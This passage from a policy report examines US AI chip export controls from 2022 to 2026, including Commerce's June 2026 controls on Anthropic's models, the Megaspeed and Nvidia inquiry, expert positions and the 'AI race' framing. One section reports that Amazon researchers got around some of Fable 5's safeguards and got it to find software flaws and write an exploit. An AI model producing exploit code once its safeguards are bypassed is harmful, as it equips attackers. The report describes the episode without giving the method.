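Sacks left in March 2026, and Krishnan was about to follow. Axios reported that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council carried on their work, but that influence passed to a broader group. Lutnick gained the most from the change. Colleagues had once complained that he strayed off message on television and didn't understand the limits of his department's authority, but by mid-June he was leading talks on access to advanced AI models alongside the G7 summit of rich democracies.

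Bessent gained influence too, although his department has no direct role in testing AI. Companies and banks trusted him, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, listened when he warned about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial system. Lutnick and Bessent, who had the most say over AI exports in the summer of 2026, both made their careers in finance rather than at CSET or in Silicon Valley.

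### The controls on Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the government began early in 2026, when the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare and the Pentagon designated it a "supply-chain risk", as Bove recounts. A federal appeals court voted two to one in September to uphold the designation, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

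Commerce acted in June for a different reason, after Amazon raised security concerns about an Anthropic model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security specialists. Amazon researchers got around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Amazon took its concerns to Bessent, and Anthropic received Lutnick's letter on 12 June.

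The two sides describe that day differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in October that Anthropic had refused to pull back the model and was under export controls within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. Both accounts could be true, since the company may have refused because it found the evidence weak.

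Lutnick wrote that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But his order covered all foreigners. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order: a power in the 2018 act to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of military intelligence use.

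The law firm found little precedent for either use. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export. A bill before Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

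The letter also avoided much of the usual argument between departments. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said an "is informed" letter doesn't need formal approval from the other departments that review licences, according to S&P Global. The letter was issued three days after the models' release, while the October 2022 rule took more than a year of work.

Objections came quickly. In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress asked Commerce whether it had followed the consultation and public notice requirements of the 2018 act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A customer with staff in Canada sued. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. They included security leaders at Nvidia, the company most opposed to chip controls, even though Anthropic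 is the company most in favour of them.

The government lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 in a letter citing significant progress (Fortune, 2026). Four days later, he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after BIS reassessed the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

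In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It also tested older and weaker models, including ones from OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot. They found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. These were the company's own tests, though Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department agreed that both its old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

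If Anthropic's results are right, blocking Fable kept very little from Chinese or Russian intelligence, which could have used a Chinese model instead. But the government did get Anthropic to promise earlier access to new models, staff to work beside government testers, computing power for government research and advance copies of the company's threat reports. Officials had created export controls to slow China, but the controls had also become a way to discipline an American company. Asked in October whether they were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, Michael said that they were.

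### What this means for claims about Anthropic's influence

Anthropic lost nearly every argument over export policy in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with critics' claim that its friends steer that policy. On 30 April it publicly asked the government to keep and tighten the diffusion rule, but BIS dropped the rule two weeks later. It also criticised the return of the H20. In January 2026, a week after BIS set the terms for selling advanced chips to China, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The government then blacklisted the company and cut off its best products.

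The network may have had influence under Biden, when friends of Anthropic held office, but any such influence depended on who was in power. Under Trump the same ties became a liability, because his officials resented Anthropic for hiring people from the Biden administration. Having Amazon as one of its largest investors didn't protect Anthropic either, since Amazon's complaint set off the June order.

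Anthropic did have access to the government, however. It says it worked for ten weeks with OSTP, the Treasury, Commerce and the National Cyber Director on Trump's June executive order on AI. This access helps explain how it got the controls lifted in 18 days, though it had to make concessions. In November, a month after Michael said the company's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion, the administration tightened the chip rules, as Anthropic had long wanted. Policy can move towards a company's position while the government is still punishing that company, so a policy that matches a company's position is poor evidence of the company's influence.

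### Megaspeed and Nvidia

The November tightening came during an inquiry into how Nvidia's chips reach China. Megaspeed is a Singapore data centre company that bought them in large numbers. In a joint statement with Commerce, the Department of Justice (2026) gave the official history on 17 November:

- In 2024 Commerce opened an investigation into possible export violations by Megaspeed.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company.
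- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected its premises with Singapore police.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

The departments haven't announced charges against Megaspeed. They said that under Trump prosecutors had charged 17 people in six other chip-smuggling investigations, which suggests that enforcement continued while advocates of chip sales had more influence.

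Other accounts are less flattering, but they rest mostly on unnamed officials. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) collects them and marks them as allegations. In one, reported by the New York Times, Nvidia's general counsel emailed the BIS investigators in August 2025 and said Kessler had approved the contact. The staff declined to meet, and Kessler told them to handle the case "strictly by the book". If the story is accurate, Nvidia had access to the head of the agency investigating its customer but gained nothing from it. Singapore's government also says it received little help from Washington when it asked in September 2025.

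Administration officials now dispute who is responsible for the delay. Bessent said on 13 November that "Commerce has the pen". Three days later Trump said Lutnick "might have delayed it", but defended him.

On 12 November Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned, without giving a reason. Lawmakers were already asking about an undisclosed connection between him and a former Megaspeed executive, which they treat as a security question. Eleven days later the board unanimously reinstated him. Trump, who had publicly called for the reinstatement, took credit for it, saying "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do" (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). He also said he had heard from the attorney general that nothing in the government's possession showed Huang breaking the law (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*).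 The Justice Department was still investigating Nvidia's former customer at the time.

Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that Trump had phoned him twice while Huang was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Trump helped Huang get his job back while Congress was investigating Nvidia, which is a closer tie than any other between a company and the government in this field.

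At the same hearing, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said his company had complied with the controls. Prosecutors are treating Nvidia as a witness rather than the focus of their criminal cases, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026). *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asking "why our government let him do that". Lutnick is due to answer that question on 17 December, and the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't appear.

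### The rules tighten again

BIS issued its rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad on 19 November, a week after Huang resigned. The scandal may have sped up its release, but officials are unlikely to have written such a technical rule in a week. The rule avoids the legal weakness of the June letter because the licence applies to shipping the chips themselves, so Commerce doesn't have to claim that renting out computing power is an export. Nash reports that Commerce has also restricted seven Asian firms.

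Congress wants to go further in the defence bill. According to Faisal, the three chip measures needed approval from only one more lawmaker, Tim Scott, the committee's chairman. Negotiators may release the text within days. Lobbying has still had some effect. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the current one would allow this with American permission. Nvidia has begun to adapt. On 30 November it said that companies abroad that rent out its chips would have to install software that can track the chips for government audits.

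### How much changed?

| | When Trump took office, January 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell chips for China | Licence needed, normally refused | No change; Congress may ban sales for at least 18 months |
| H200 for China | Licence needed, normally refused | Case-by-case approval with a 25 per cent duty; Nvidia has stopped selling it |
| H20 for China | No licence needed | Licence needed |
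| Chipmaking tools for China | Broad restrictions | Broad restrictions; the MATCH Act would add more |
| Chips abroad that Chinese companies rent | Diffusion rule due to limit chip imports by most countries from May | Licence needed for data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale |

Personnel changes altered the policy, though mostly for chips just below the most advanced. The best evidence is the order of events in 2025. Sacks and Krishnan lost the argument over the H20 in April and won it in July, after Rubio had cut back the office most likely to oppose them. China's control of rare earths probably determined when Trump gave way, but it doesn't explain why he later approved a chip nearly seven times as powerful as the H20. Sacks, Krishnan and Huang had given him a reason to see that sale as a US victory.

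Their departure from the White House had less effect. Eight months after Sacks left, the administration tightened the rules on rented chips, and the Treasury, which had resisted the 2022 controls, helped write the new ones. But the H200 policy remained after both advisers had gone, presumably because Trump had adopted it as his own. The ban on the best chips, the limits on chipmaking tools and Washington's claim to authority over foreign-made chips remained through every change of staff from 2022 to 2026. No group of former colleagues was in office throughout, so something other than the old network kept those controls in place.

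## Did the overlap narrow the range of views on export controls?

The range of views on export controls differed between institutions and changed over time. Under Biden, officials debated how to restrict China's access to advanced chips much more than whether to restrict it. People outside government continued to publish arguments for selling the chips to China. The White House accepted those arguments in 2025, while congressional committees still heard mostly from people who wanted tighter rules.

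### Five positions on chips

A writer on AI chips and China can ask the government to extend export controls, keep them as they are, allow sales of older chips, let companies sell freely, or rely on other measures instead.

Those who want to extend the controls mostly argue that the existing ones have gaps. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, gave the Senate Anthropic's view. He had coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council, yet he thought the administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI*. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, asked a House subcommittee to strengthen the controls on chipmaking equipment. Alperovitch (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, spoke as chairman of the Silverado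 Policy Accelerator, a think tank. He compared selling China the best chips to selling the Soviets rockets during the moon race, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026).

Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, gave the most detailed account of the leaks. David Feith was once the NSC's senior director for technology and is now at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. One gap he described was accidental. Biden's officials had made an older limit on Chinese companies abroad part of the diffusion rule, so when Trump's officials stopped enforcing that rule, the older limit apparently lapsed too. For months, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy servers with Blackwell chips that its parent couldn't buy at home. BIS said on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence.

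Others want Washington to keep denying China advanced chips. One is Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, whose testimony for the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) was published as *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026). Oren Cass, of the conservative think tank American Compass, told the same hearing that denying adversaries advanced computing power was a matter of national security. He then said he had copied that line word for word from the Trump administration. Lohn (2026) of CSET, in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, asked for more money for BIS and favoured collecting data on where chips end up, though he said such checks have drawbacks.

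Twenty people took this position on one chip, Nvidia's H20, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on H20 Restrictions* (2025), sent two weeks after Nvidia announced it would resume selling the chip. They argued that the H20 outperforms even the H100 at running trained models, that the Chinese military would end up using it, and that every H20 takes up factory capacity that could make chips for American developers.

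Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) makes the case for selling older chips. It builds on an article Jake Sullivan and a co-author published in *Foreign Affairs* the month before. They argued that much depends on whether AI is about to accelerate towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at all mental tasks, or level off for a long time. If it accelerates, they wanted controls as tight as the government could enforce. The Brookings article replied that progress had already levelled off, so under strict controls American firms would lose their biggest foreign market for little gain.

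That premise was out of date within two months. As Lohn said at his hearing, by April Anthropic's Mythos had found so many software flaws that the company could not keep up with the list. By the article's own reasoning, this supports tighter controls.

Few people want no restrictions at all, but the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, comes fairly close. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025) accepts a ban on sales to the Chinese military but calls the loss of the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". Six months later, ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) examined how a complete break with that market would affect American chip companies. It concedes that the actual controls are much more limited, so its results apply to a policy that nobody has adopted.

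Hardly anyone proposes replacing the controls outright. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London institute Chatham House, comes closest. It argues that hardware controls alone won't stop China from developing advanced AI. Lohn wants to keep the controls and add more visas for foreign researchers and better security at AI companies.

| Institution | Author and date | Position | Relevant ties |
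|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chhabra, December 2025 | Extend | CSET, Biden's NSC, Hoover Institution |
| Council on Foreign Relations | McGuire, November 2025 | Extend | National Security Commission on AI, Biden's NSC |
| Hudson Institute | Feith, June 2026 | Extend | NSC, State Department; signed the H20 letter |
| Silverado Policy Accelerator | Alperovitch, April 2026 | Extend | None identified |
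| CSET | Lohn, April 2026 | Keep, with better enforcement | Coefficient Giving was CSET's main early funder |
| FDD | Matt Pottinger, January 2026 | Keep | Trump's first NSC; signed the H20 letter |
| American Compass | Cass, January 2026 | Keep | Signed the H20 letter |
| CNAS | Liza Tobin, July 2025 | Keep | NSC; signed the H20 letter; Coefficient Giving has funded CNAS |
| Institute for Progress | Tim Fist, July 2025 | Keep | Signed the H20 letter |
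| Foundation for American Innovation | Samuel Hammond, July 2025 | Keep | Signed the H20 letter; his institute runs a workshop with Horizon |
| Brookings | Commentary, February 2026 | Allow older chips | Published Khan and Flynn's 2020 paper |
| ITIF | Commentary, May 2025 | Sell, except to the military | A colleague signed the H20 letter |

Ten of the twelve support extending or keeping the controls. One would allow exports of older chips, and another would allow sales to everyone but the military. None proposes replacing the controls with something else.

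This sample is small and lopsided. It includes one statement from each of twelve institutions whose people testified, signed the letter or published a clear position between May 2025 and June 2026. It leaves out RAND, the Carnegie Endowment, OpenAI and two well-known sceptics, the consultant Paul Triolo and the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Six of the ten people on the restriction side signed the same letter, so the ten statements aren't all separate judgements. All ten come from a hearing or the letter, while both dissents come from essays. The table is therefore better evidence of whom Congress listened to than of what experts think.

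One author's view also can't be taken as the whole institute's. Michael Brown of ITIF signed the H20 letter less than three months after his think tank had attacked the controls. CSIS has published both *Balancing the Ledger*, which finds that the controls appear to have had a significant impact on China's chip industry, and the more sceptical *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*. It also runs a series of paired opposing essays, including *Back & Forth 5*, in which Macchiavelli, a finance professor, asks whether the controls do more harm than good.

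Of the ten people on the restriction side, only three, Chhabra, McGuire and Lohn, have worked at CSET or for the National Security Commission on AI. Feith and Pottinger came up through Republican foreign policy, and Cass leads a conservative economic think tank. The former colleagues who worked on the 2022 controls are now a minority of the people defending those controls.

### Do the controls help China's chip industry?

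Most of the dissenters' arguments rest on a prediction that China will learn to make its own chips if it is cut off from American ones. Supporters answer that China was already trying. FDD (2025) points out that Beijing has put billions of dollars into its chip industry through a national fund since 2014. Feith adds that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles without comparable American controls to spur it.

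These examples show that China can build an industry without American controls, but not that controls wouldn't speed one up. They also show how often China has caught up. McGuire gave a better reply when he told ChinaTalk that AI chips are the hardest product for China to copy, because they are made with the most complicated machines on earth, which China can't buy. Western companies also paid little attention to some of the industries China overtook, whereas they are spending enormous sums on AI chips.

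The two sides also disagree about other countries' markets. The Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, a partisan commentary, makes the sales side's case most plainly, arguing that a government that builds its data centres on Huawei chips and software will find it too expensive to switch to American ones later. McGuire answers that Huawei would first have to meet demand at home, which it is nowhere near doing. Feith says that selling China more chips would help its companies train better models and sell whole AI systems abroad. Both replies depend on Huawei's output being limited, so better production figures would do more to settle this dispute than further argument about who depends on whom.

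McGuire also noticed that the 2025 policy gave American chip companies a reason to exaggerate how good Chinese chips were, because Washington would allow a chip only if it was slightly better than China's best. Supporters of the controls have an incentive to understate the quality of Chinese chips, since a weak Huawei makes the controls look successful.

### What the controls did to Chinese AI

The controls seem to have held back Chinese hardware much more than Chinese models. Feith says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and he cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Yet Lohn says Chinese models have tended to be only about half a year behind the American leaders. Smuggling is one reason. Feith also cites an Epoch AI estimate that chips equivalent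 to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. The middle figure, about 660,000, would be a third of all China's AI computing power. Chinese developers have also learned to use computing power more efficiently. Jin and colleagues found that China's research shifted towards techniques that save computing power after the 2022 controls, though the timing doesn't prove that the controls caused the shift. The two clearest successes for export controls came earlier. By McGuire's account, Huawei had the world's most powerful AI chip on paper in 2019, then made none until 2024 because Washington had cut it off from TSMC. Feith's best example is the block on EUV machines, which dates from 2019. Both measures began in Trump's first term, before CSET's former staff took office, so one could reasonably accept that export controls work and still doubt the 2022 ban on chips.

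### Who signed and who testified

The H20 letter shows that support for restrictions is now broad. Half of its 20 signatories listed past government or military service, and they had served under presidents of both parties, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision to Allow H20* (2025). None listed CSET, RAND or an AI company as an affiliation, so any clique that organised the letter was not the one critics usually describe.

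The signatories did share sources of information. The letter relies on an April 2025 paper about the H20 that Fist wrote with two colleagues at the Institute for Progress. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) had cited the same paper in a letter to Lutnick ten days earlier. A year later, Feith took his production estimates from the same institute. Advocates of restrictions far outnumber their sources of data, so one mistaken estimate could appear in several testimonies and look like independent agreement.

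Committee pages, such as House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Export Control Loopholes* (2025), and the witnesses' written statements show who spoke at four hearings on China and either AI or chips.

| Date | Committee | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | House Foreign Affairs subcommittee | Dean Ball (Foundation for American Innovation), Chris McGuire (Council on Foreign Relations), Kevin Wolf (the law firm Akin Gump) |
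| 2 December 2025 | Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee | Tarun Chhabra (Anthropic), Greg Allen (CSIS), Chris Miller (American Enterprise Institute), James Mulvenon (Pamir Consulting) |
| 14 January 2026 | House Foreign Affairs | Matt Pottinger, Oren Cass (American Compass), Jon Finer (Biden's principal deputy national security adviser) |
| 16 April 2026 | House China committee | Dmitri Alperovitch (Silverado), Yusuf Mahmood (America First Policy Institute), Kyle Chan (Brookings) |

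None of these 13 witnesses came from a chip maker or ITIF. At least six had publicly called for keeping or expanding the controls: McGuire, Chhabra, Mulvenon, Pottinger, Cass and Alperovitch. Three of those six had signed the H20 letter, as had Feith, who testified in June. A senator who followed these hearings would have heard little of the case for selling chips to China.

This doesn't show that the witnesses persuaded the committees. Chairmen invite people whose views they want on the record, and at the December hearing senators of both parties already agreed that the government must do more to counter China in AI, according to MeriTalk. One hearing was called "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party," so the committee had probably made up its mind before the witnesses spoke.

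Voters may also have had some influence. A poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found 60 per cent support for the Chip Security Act and 15 per cent opposition (*Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds*). Few people have firm opinions about chip tracking before being polled, so the lack of strong opposition is probably a more reliable finding than the level of support.

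### What surveys of experts found

The most useful survey covers people with no obvious stake in the dispute. For *Chip War*, in about September 2025, the Clark Center put three statements to a standing panel of 45 leading economists, most at American universities, and 41 answered. The centre weighted each answer by the economist's confidence.

Most respondents (57 per cent) were uncertain whether the controls would contribute substantially to US technological dominance of the chip industry over the next ten years, and more of the rest disagreed than agreed. Sixty-three per cent agreed that the controls would substantially raise China's presence in the industry, and 4 per cent disagreed. The last statement covered sanctions, export restrictions and tariffs together, and 80 per cent disagreed that historians would judge these to have made the typical American substantially better off.

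The economists were therefore much less sure than the witnesses in Congress that the controls would work. But the survey question was about the chip industry over ten years, while supporters of the controls care most about AI computing power over the next few. One panellist, Ivan Werning of MIT, thought the controls would probably help in the short term but was much less certain about ten years. A supporter who expects the next few years of AI to be decisive could fully agree with him.

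Another panellist, Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale, wrote that she had been sceptical until her own research convinced her that past controls had slowed China down. Her change of mind is a small counterexample to the idea that people come to favour the controls only because of their jobs or grants.

No comparable survey covers people who work on the policy itself. For *Surveying the Experts*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) questioned 79 former officials and China specialists in December 2025 and found plenty of disagreement. About a third expected US-China relations to become more antagonistic in 2026, a third expected more cooperation, and a third expected no change. But the survey's 17 questions did not include whether chip controls were a good idea. Answers to that question would have been better evidence of the range of expert opinion than any table of testimonies.

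### Did positions vanish?

The overlap did not narrow the range of published views. On 28 September, Fortune (2022) ran a warning that allies would tire of the controls, that China would find other suppliers, and that it might learn to make advanced chips itself because it had more science and engineering PhDs than any other country. In January 2023, CNAS posted an argument for keeping China dependent on American technology. CSET, the former employer of several of the officials responsible for the controls, also had critics of them on its staff. Two of these critics co-wrote *The Limits of the China Chip Ban* for *Foreign Affairs* (Dohmen, Feldgoise and Kupchan, 2024). *US-China chip export debate highlights risks for AI leadership* (Mitchell, 2025) describes a public debate at Johns Hopkins University in 2025 about whether the chip restrictions would help America keep its lead.

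In 2020, Khan and Flynn recommended selling China advanced chips for commercial use. That position nearly disappeared inside the Biden administration, which considered the Treasury's related argument and rejected it. The later disagreements that officials recall were mostly about how far the restrictions should go and how to get allies to join them. Fortune's warning came nine days before the October rules, when officials had been working on them for more than a year.

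Perhaps no one involved in making the policy ever advocated negotiated limits on military AI. Trump later let China buy the H20 chip in exchange for rare-earth magnets, but this was a trade deal that did not require China to show any restraint in AI.

### Did dissenters lack access?

Under Biden, Estevez's bureau heard the chip companies' case but decided against them. There is no public record of independent critics requesting meetings and failing to get them when supporters with similar credentials succeeded. Without such a record, this test can't show that anyone excluded the critics. However, academics have no lobbyists to arrange meetings for them, and many may never have asked for one.

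Since 2025, supporters and opponents of wider chip sales to China have had access to different parts of the government. Huang could reach Trump directly, and two of the president's own advisers favoured wider sales. Opponents dominated the congressional hearings. Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved several control bills in April, and that the White House and industry were likely to object. Someone who studied only the hearings, or only the White House in the summer of 2025, would conclude that one side had no voice. Huang's kind of access mattered more that summer, because a president can approve a chip sale while a witness can only advise against it.

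### Did views follow ties?

People's views on export controls did not closely follow their institutional ties. Pottinger, Feith and Cass came to support restrictions independently of CSET, and Brown disagreed with his colleagues at ITIF. At CSET, Khan had recommended allowing commercial chip sales, which the administration he joined then banned. If CSET had taught its staff a doctrine, that doctrine would have included allowing those sales, and the policy his former colleagues pursued in government contradicted it.

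The range of views in Coefficient Giving's circle does look narrower than in the whole field in one respect. Critics at the think tanks it has funded tend to question how well the controls work or how the government should run them. Kilcrease's *Choking on Export Controls?* (2025) revisits the argument she made at CNAS in 2023 that chip controls had to be targeted and needed allied cooperation. Lohn worries about enforcement. Proposals to sell China chips on a large scale have come mostly from elsewhere, such as ITIF, Nvidia and the White House. The commentary that CNAS posted in 2023 is an exception. There may be others, and a handful of authors is far too few to separate the funder's influence on people's views from its selection of people who already held them.

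This narrower range of views more likely comes from whom funders choose to support. If a funder backs people because they think computing power is worth controlling, those people can disagree about nearly everything else and still never ask whether the controls should exist.

### Did policy change when the people changed?

The overlap partly narrowed the range of views. Sales of chips just below the most advanced resumed under Sacks and Krishnan, but the ban on the most advanced chips remained. In early 2026, congressional committees and the White House had much the same evidence but moved in opposite directions, which suggests that evidence alone was not driving opinion. The White House had new advisers who favoured sales, while the committees had a bipartisan majority that had opposed sales for years.

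### How strong is the case that the debate narrowed?

The argument that the overlap narrowed the range of views is strongest for 2021 and 2022. A small group of former colleagues worked in the office that coordinated the decision, understood the technology better than most of the people they were persuading, and had chosen the subject themselves. At least one of them had published the case for commercial chip sales, so ignorance can't explain its absence from their recollections. Critics outside government had no draft to answer until companies disclosed the first restrictions, about five weeks before the full rules came out, so the options could narrow without anyone silencing an opponent.

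Defenders of the group can reply that officials may have dropped the idea of selling chips because of what they had learned. Some had concluded that China would replace American suppliers anyway and that computing power would decide who led in AI. Chip makers, which had far more money than any think tank, argued for sales throughout. Donors mostly support people who already agree with them, so the grants can't show that money changed anyone's opinion.

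The reply is a good answer to the charge that opinions were bought, but a weaker one to the charge that the debate was narrow. Officials can hire people who sincerely agree with one another, listen politely to Nvidia, and still have nobody on the staff whose job is to argue for selling to China. The Treasury argued for it for a while, but from outside the White House. It is also hard to say that the evidence left no room for doubt, since most of the distinguished outside economists surveyed were still unsure three years later.

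The ties probably narrowed the options on commercial chip sales to China for about three years, mainly through hiring. An election then made allowing the sales an option again. The people who revived that option also had close ties, to investors and to the company that wanted to make the sales.

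## Did the overlap narrow the range of views on racing China?

People who disagree completely about chip exports to China often agree about racing. Trump's AI Action Plan, with "Winning the Race" on its cover, came out in the same month as the decision to let H20 sales to China resume. Those sales annoyed Washington's national security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), but both they and the administration wanted the United States to win. Anthropic, by contrast, wants strict chip controls partly so that American labs have room to slow down. The range of views on racing could therefore have been narrow even while the debate on chips was open, so the two need to be examined separately.

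### The case for a lead

Chhabra, who runs national security policy at Anthropic, told ChinaTalk in September 2025 that he saw three contests with China: building the best models, spreading American AI around the world, and using AI in the economy and the armed forces. He saw the race as urgent because Anthropic forecast that AI would have transformative abilities within three years. He argued that anyone who thinks this forecast is even 60 or 70 per cent likely to be right shouldn't let the race be close. He said AI could probably already repeat the Equifax breach, a huge theft of Americans' credit records in 2017, for under fifty cents.

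Fast progress alone doesn't make a lead decisive. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, set out the chain of predictions that does:

1. AI becomes able to do most AI research, so it speeds up its own improvement.
2. Whoever gets there first pulls further ahead, even from a small lead.
3. The leader uses its AI to build weapons and defences that no rival can match.
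4. The leader can then stop every other country's AI programme, by threat or by force.

The leader also has to keep control of its own AI throughout. On the second step, Amadori and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". If that step fails, a country six months ahead has only a six-month lead. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects Chinese labs to follow closely even if American ones reach superintelligence, much as other countries followed the United States in building the atomic bomb.

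Trump's officials wanted the US to lead in AI but did not necessarily believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, was imminent. Krishnan called that idea a harmful distraction. Sacks said winning meant that the world ran on American technology, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Trump's advisers in 2025 thus defined winning by market share, whereas some of Biden's officials had defined it as building AGI.

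When the government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models in June 2026, Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* argued that the White House and the company were less divided than they seemed. The article is right about racing China. The two sides were fighting over who controls the best models, but they agreed that those models should be American.

### The claim that the West invented the race

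Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, stated the opposing view in the title of *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. He wrote elsewhere that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote that line with approval in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

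This claim is only about a race to superintelligence, and China could compete hard in AI without joining one. Amadori and colleagues also quote Ó hÉigeartaigh accepting as plausible the theory behind the race, that the leader could at some point turn its lead into a lasting global advantage.

His evidence is mostly about who tells the story and what they want. Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others, and it gives these examples among many:

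- In 2017 Sam Altman warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "Manhattan Project" for AGI and said OpenAI would need billions of public dollars to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, whom senators were questioning about a data scandal, warned that restricting work on facial recognition would put America behind Chinese companies.
- In 2024 a website that Andreessen Horowitz paid for said that a California AI safety bill would let China take the lead.
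- In 2025 OpenAI's comments on the planned AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, in support of everything from data centres to looser copyright rules.

Anthropic and Google also wrote about foreign competition in their comments on the plan, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

All of this is good evidence that companies find the story useful. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The examples are much weaker evidence that companies created the belief. A firm will repeat a claim that helps it whether or not the claim is true, and a list of examples doesn't show how often people with nothing to sell said the same thing. Companies have also used the story to support different policies. Andreessen Horowitz used it to argue against regulation,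 Anthropic uses it to argue for chip controls, and Nvidia uses it to argue for chip sales.

At least one of the people who wrote the 2022 controls had doubts about the rhetoric of an AI arms race. In *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, a 2020 essay listed on the site of the think tank CSET, Buchanan wrote that such talk often outpaced the technology, though he still thought chips mattered.

### What Chinese officials say

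Official Chinese documents mostly support Ó hÉigeartaigh on superintelligence, though not on competition in general. The State Council's 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and American fears of a race date from its publication. But the AI+ Initiative of 2025, the country's main AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI and focuses on getting AI into industry and coping with an ageing population. The five-year plan that Beijing released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, neither of which was a race with a winner.

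One reply to this is that Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Another is that governments don't publish everything. Transformer answers that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, an effort that would be much harder to hide than a change of aim.

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that China's focus on applications suits a country with fewer advanced chips. If so, American chip controls may be part of the reason China isn't racing. A supporter of the controls would call that success, while a critic would say the United States is spending heavily to beat a country that isn't racing. The documents don't show which view is right.

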